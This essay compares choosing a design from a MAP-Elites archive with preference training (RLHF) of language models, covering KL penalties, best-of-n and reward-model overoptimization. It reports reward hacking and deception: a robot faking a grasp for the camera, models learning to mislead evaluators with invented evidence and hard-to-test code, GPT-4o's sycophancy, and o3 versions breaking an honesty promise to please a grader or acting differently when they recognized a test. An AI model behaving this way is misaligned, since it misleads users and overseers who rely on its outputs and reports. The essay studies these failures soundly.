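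The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started. It is the average, over the outputs the new model produces, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence, where the developer chooses β. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution, in which each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward. If one output's reward is 2 points higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by 7.4 when β = 1 and by 55 when β = 0.5.

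### How many judgments, and how far they reach

A designer can make a final choice with a single judgment, and even a full knockout among 577 airfoils takes 576 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues needed about as many to train simulated robots on simple tasks. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score, and one robot learned to do backflips from 900. For the Atari games they used 5,500, with mixed results. People compared clips one or two seconds long and usually answered within three to five seconds, so making the comparisons took between half an hour and five hours.

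Reward models for text seem to need more comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that their reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used up to 300,000. In both studies a larger reward model supplied the labels, which avoided the large expense of human labelling. At 30 seconds per comparison, people would need 2,500 hours to make 300,000 comparisons.

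Extra comparisons help less and less. Aouad and colleagues proved a limit on the average gain in true reward, for true rewards that follow a bell curve with standard deviation s:

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only about 40%. Their experimental results fitted the predicted shape well, although a plain logarithm of M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.

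Random mistakes matter much less in preference feedback than in a final choice. In one version of the experiment, the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, and the gain still grew roughly as predicted. Mistakes that many raters share are more harmful. When Burnap and colleagues asked people to rate the strength of brackets, whole groups made the same errors, and more ratings from those groups would only have trained a reward model to reproduce their misconception more precisely.

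Preference feedback takes a lot of work, but it applies human judgments to many more outputs than a final choice, which covers only one design or a few. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of what their agents did, and the reward model scored the rest. A language model has to answer prompts that nobody has written yet, so no one can pick out its good outputs in advance.

### Why exploits of approval are harder to see

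Suppose a language model gives 100 wrong answers. A reviewer would recognize 60 of them as wrong, and the other 40 look right. The reward model learned from people like this reviewer, so it scores the convincing answers 2 points higher. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the convincing answers by 7.4, so 83% of the wrong answers now look right. The reviewer is as careful and skilled as before but now catches only 17% of the wrong answers, down from 60%.

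As an invented example, suppose that 100 airfoils have falsely low drag figures and that an expert could see the fault in 60 of them. The search selects for low drag regardless of whether a fault is visible. If visible and hidden faults lower the computed drag equally, the expert can still recognize about 60% of the faulty airfoils that survive. This advantage is limited because a designer who trusts the displayed score may never look for the fault.

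An early example comes from the same research project as the backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it to evaluators, who judged by the camera image. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

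Krcah's toppling creatures exploited a formula for height and looked absurd on video. The robot's behavior succeeded because it looked right on video, so a second camera would have helped, but watching more clips from the same angle would not.

### Evaluators before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge a model's work before and after the model went through preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgments.

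The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, each with a different reward model. They didn't have enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model for those, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward stood in for the judgments of the students, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study.

| What the model learned to satisfy | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
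|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on judgments of this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Two simple tests (programs) | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were correct only slightly more often. The students who evaluated programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Some of its wrong programs passed every test a student wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. The trained model's code was also more tangled, so students relied more on testing and less on reading it. When the trained model answered questions about passages incorrectly, it gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence than before.

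The question-answering results are weaker than they look. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them to 482. According to a language model that checked the shortened texts, nearly nine in ten no longer contained enough to settle the question. The reward models scored answers without any of the passage. This training couldn't teach the model to answer correctly, so it is not surprising that the model learned to be persuasive instead.

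Other researchers later reran the version with the general reward model. They restored the full passages, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training to about 70%, and the exploit disappeared. It was also absent when they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, so the original result seems to depend on details of the setup. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, since real judges often lack the time to check a long text.

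The experiment shows what can happen when the score can't reflect correctness, as in some real judging, but not how often ordinary preference training has this effect. The programming result has held up better, though the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The programming experiment is closer to an archive than to preference training, because its score was a computed test that left out most of what a correct program must do.

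### Measuring selection in nats

*Best-of-n* sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. The language model produces n outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This resembles taking the top design from an archive. A formula gives how far this choice moves the output distribution.

Rank every possible output by reward, and let u be an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random output is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, so its probability density is 1. The best of n has density n × u^(n−1), which is concentrated near the top. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n × u^(n−1)) over the outputs picked. Since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n, the result is

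KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The unit is the *nat*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. If a model has only two possible answers and they are equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples one takes. The formula is nearly exact when the same output rarely appears twice.

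| Outputs to choose from | Upper bound on the KL divergence | Highest possible chance of beating one fresh random output |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.3 nats | 96.2% |
| 577 | 5.4 nats | 99.8% |
| 62,500 | 10.0 nats | over 99.99% |

At 5.4 nats, the outputs picked are on (geometric) average about 210 times as likely as they were before selection. Choosing from a hundred times as many outputs raises the bound by less than 5 nats. The bound also holds if a person picks by a fixed taste, because the formula doesn't depend on where the ranking comes from.

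This is only a loose analogy for an archive. The formula assumes n independent samples from one source, whereas elites are altered copies of one another and have already beaten other designs in their cells. The 5.4 nats would at most describe the final pick, not the earlier selection that produced the 577 airfoils. The archive also deliberately spreads its designs over the grid, so they aren't typical of what the search generates. And people who form their preferences while browsing don't have a fixed ranking.

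Using more nats also doesn't mean that preference training selects more strongly. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method usually used in step 3, moves a model much further than best-of-n for a similar gain in reward. Part of that movement is unrelated to reward. They advise against using KL divergence to compare methods.

### What happens when the score is pushed too far

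Gao and colleagues studied how the true reward changes as a model is optimized for a predicted one. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's comparisons, then optimized language models for the smaller models' scores.

The true reward first rose and then fell, while the predicted reward kept rising. For best-of-n, the gain in true reward followed

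R = d × (α − γd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and γ are constants fitted to the data. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted what happened at 60,000. To see the effect, take α = 1 and γ = 0.2, which are invented values. The best of 577 outputs then has a true gain of 1.24 and the best of 62,500 has a gain of 1.16, so the much larger choice ends in a slightly worse pick.

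Random error alone wouldn't make the true reward fall as the predicted reward rises. Suppose the predicted reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Outputs predicted to be 2 points above the mean are then, on average, 1 point above it, and those predicted to be 4 points above are 2 points above. These predictions are too high, but higher-scoring outputs are still better on average. The true reward would fall only with a worse kind of error, such as the reward model badly overrating certain outputs. Likewise, picking the top scorer from an archive is sensible if the scores contain only random error, but it can be a bad policy if some designs exploit flaws in the scoring.

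Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. The penalty for moving away from the starting point did not improve the trade-off in these experiments. It mostly had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues suspect this depends on the settings. Because the true scores also came from a model, the study can't show whether people would have noticed the decline.

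Some newer methods train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 as the judge, reports that they have the same problem. In course slides on preference training, Lambert says that in practice the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and decline, and the answers become long and confident without being more helpful.

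### A flattering model that passed its tests

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them, a behavior researchers call *sycophancy*. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI explained in a longer post that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. These rate single answers instead of comparing two, but they serve the same purpose. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but the combination may have caused the problem, so it can't be attributed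 to the ratings alone.

People tested the finished model before its release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found it slightly "off", although their instructions covered tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. But the company decided to launch because feedback from trials with a small group of users was positive.

That launch decision was a kind of final choice between the new model and the old one. Some of the experts sensed a problem, but the company relied on the numbers instead. Those numbers included thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they partly measured the same approval that the training had rewarded. This was like an engineer checking a suspicious drag figure by running the same simulator again. A test that counted flattering answers would have been more independent.

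OpenAI could undo the mistake quickly because it still had the earlier model. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* says the rollback took 24 hours, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by April 29 and that paying users were due to get it later that day. The rollback couldn't undo advice that people had already received and perhaps acted on.

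A designer who discovers an exploit in the chosen design before construction can return to the archive and choose the design in the next cell, with almost no extra work. Once a company has built a concrete roof, the choice can't be undone, but the damage is limited to that roof. A flaw in a reward model can affect every conversation, and it is harder to remove than a bad design because developers may have to find the misleading judgments, correct the reward model and train again.

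### Models that learn what their grader rewards

A late check is less dependable for a trained language model than for an airfoil, because the model may behave differently depending on what it has learned about the tests, while an airfoil has the same shape whoever tests it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training. They trained one copy of each version on made-up documents stating that the grader, the automatic process that scores the model's outputs, rewards finishing the task by any means. They trained a second copy on made-up documents stating that the grader rewards honesty and that OpenAI's leadership cares about finishing the task. Then they put both copies in a situation where the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit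 promise to be honest.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader much more closely than the early one, even against the company leadership's stated wishes. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar upward trend, on average, in 14 coding evaluations. They also compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat on tests. On average, the ordinary model shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, and the version trained to cheat shifted 86.

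This evidence concerns reinforcement learning with automatic graders, not human approval. The o3 versions came from a run without safety training, and the researchers planted the beliefs. The result still matters to anyone who hopes a careful final review will make up for flaws in training. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that recognized the experiment as a test and chose the users' preference for that reason. A reviewer of such a model has to ask whether it would behave the same way outside the review, a question that doesn't arise with an airfoil, where a better simulator gives a better answer.

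### What preference feedback does better

A final human choice cannot replace preference training, because nobody can examine every answer a chatbot will give the way a designer can examine ten airfoils. Developers could let people choose among a few finished models, as OpenAI in effect did, but each model would still need a training signal for millions of situations that the reviewers never see.

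Preference feedback can also correct the reward model during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the results were sometimes bizarre. In the game Pong, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. When people kept comparing new clips throughout training, they could mark such behavior down and the reward model could learn from their choices. SAIL's repeated simulations similarly correct a surrogate model. A person making a final choice can reject an exploit, but the score that produced it stays the same unless somebody feeds the choice into another search.

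However, it only works for faults that people can see. More comparisons from the original camera angle would have kept rewarding the robot's fake grasp.

Christiano and colleagues also trained three reward models and mostly asked people about pairs on which the models' predictions differed. This made results worse on some tasks, so it may not always help. But a design team could similarly train several surrogate models and show the engineer the archive designs on which their predictions differ first.

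Sometimes human approval is the right goal. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip, and the result was less elegant than the backflip trained from an evaluator's comparisons of clips, which took less than an hour. When the aim is a graceful backflip or a pleasing roof, looking good is much closer to being good. Approval becomes a problem when it stands in for something people can't check at a glance, such as whether a program is correct or a roof will hold.

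### Archives scored by an AI judge

Exploits in an archive are easier for people to catch only when its fitness measures something other than appeal. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) applies MAP-Elites to creative writing, which has no physical quantity such as drag to compute. A language model writes the variations, scores their quality and assigns each text to a cell. The researchers made the cells unequal in width because equal steps in the model's ratings didn't match equal changes in the texts.

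When an AI judge scores the texts, each elite is the text it rated highest of its kind. If people's preferences shaped that judge, a text it overrates will probably also appeal to a reviewer reading quickly. The final choice is then a second opinion from a similar judge, and the reviewer loses much of the advantage that an engineer has over a drag calculation. A wrong label is just as hard to spot if both the judge and the reviewer miss the ambiguity that caused it.

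In the archive Ishida and colleagues built, a language model compares written reasons for acquiring a company. A well-written reason can enter the archive and then persuade the executive who reads it, even if the company is a bad purchase. Checking the company's accounts would therefore be a better last step than another reading. The problem may not matter much for a poem, since a poem is mostly meant to please its readers.

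### Archives inside language-model training

Developers have also begun to use archives as training material, without anyone making a final choice. *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) addresses a side effect of reinforcement learning, which often makes a model more reliable but narrower. A model that could once solve a problem in several correct ways ends up using one or two.

Their task is to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The training signal is an automatic check of whether a query returns the right result, rather than human preference.

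1. Before training, the original model writes queries for 1,000 questions. MAP-Elites builds a separate archive for each question, with cells for different approaches and query structures.
2. Only queries that return the right result may enter. If a cell is occupied, the shorter query wins.
3. During reinforcement learning, the model also practices reproducing queries from the archives. This makes up 5% of the training objective.

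The researchers then sampled 128 answers per question from each trained model. On new questions from the same dataset, their model found 9.1 different correct strategies on average, compared with 6.2 for the best alternative method. It kept 62% of the original model's correct strategies, while the other methods kept 34% to 39%. In a test with ambiguous questions, it covered both meanings 27% of the time, compared with 14% for the best alternative. Training still removed some variety, since the original model covered both meanings 37% of the time.

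Replacing the archive with ordinary correct samples from the original model reduced the number of strategies from 9.1 to 7.4, so the quality-diversity search itself made a difference. Training on the archive first and then dropping it did not help, because the variety disappeared again during reinforcement learning.

A model trained on an archive used this way can learn the archive's exploits. Suppose the task is to find French customers who ordered this year, and every French customer in the test database happens to have done so. A query that leaves out the date returns the right rows. Because it is also shorter than the correct query, it could become the elite in its cell. The model would then practice the mistake throughout training. Someone who knows SQL could spot the missing date by reading the query, but the method has no step where a person checks the queries.
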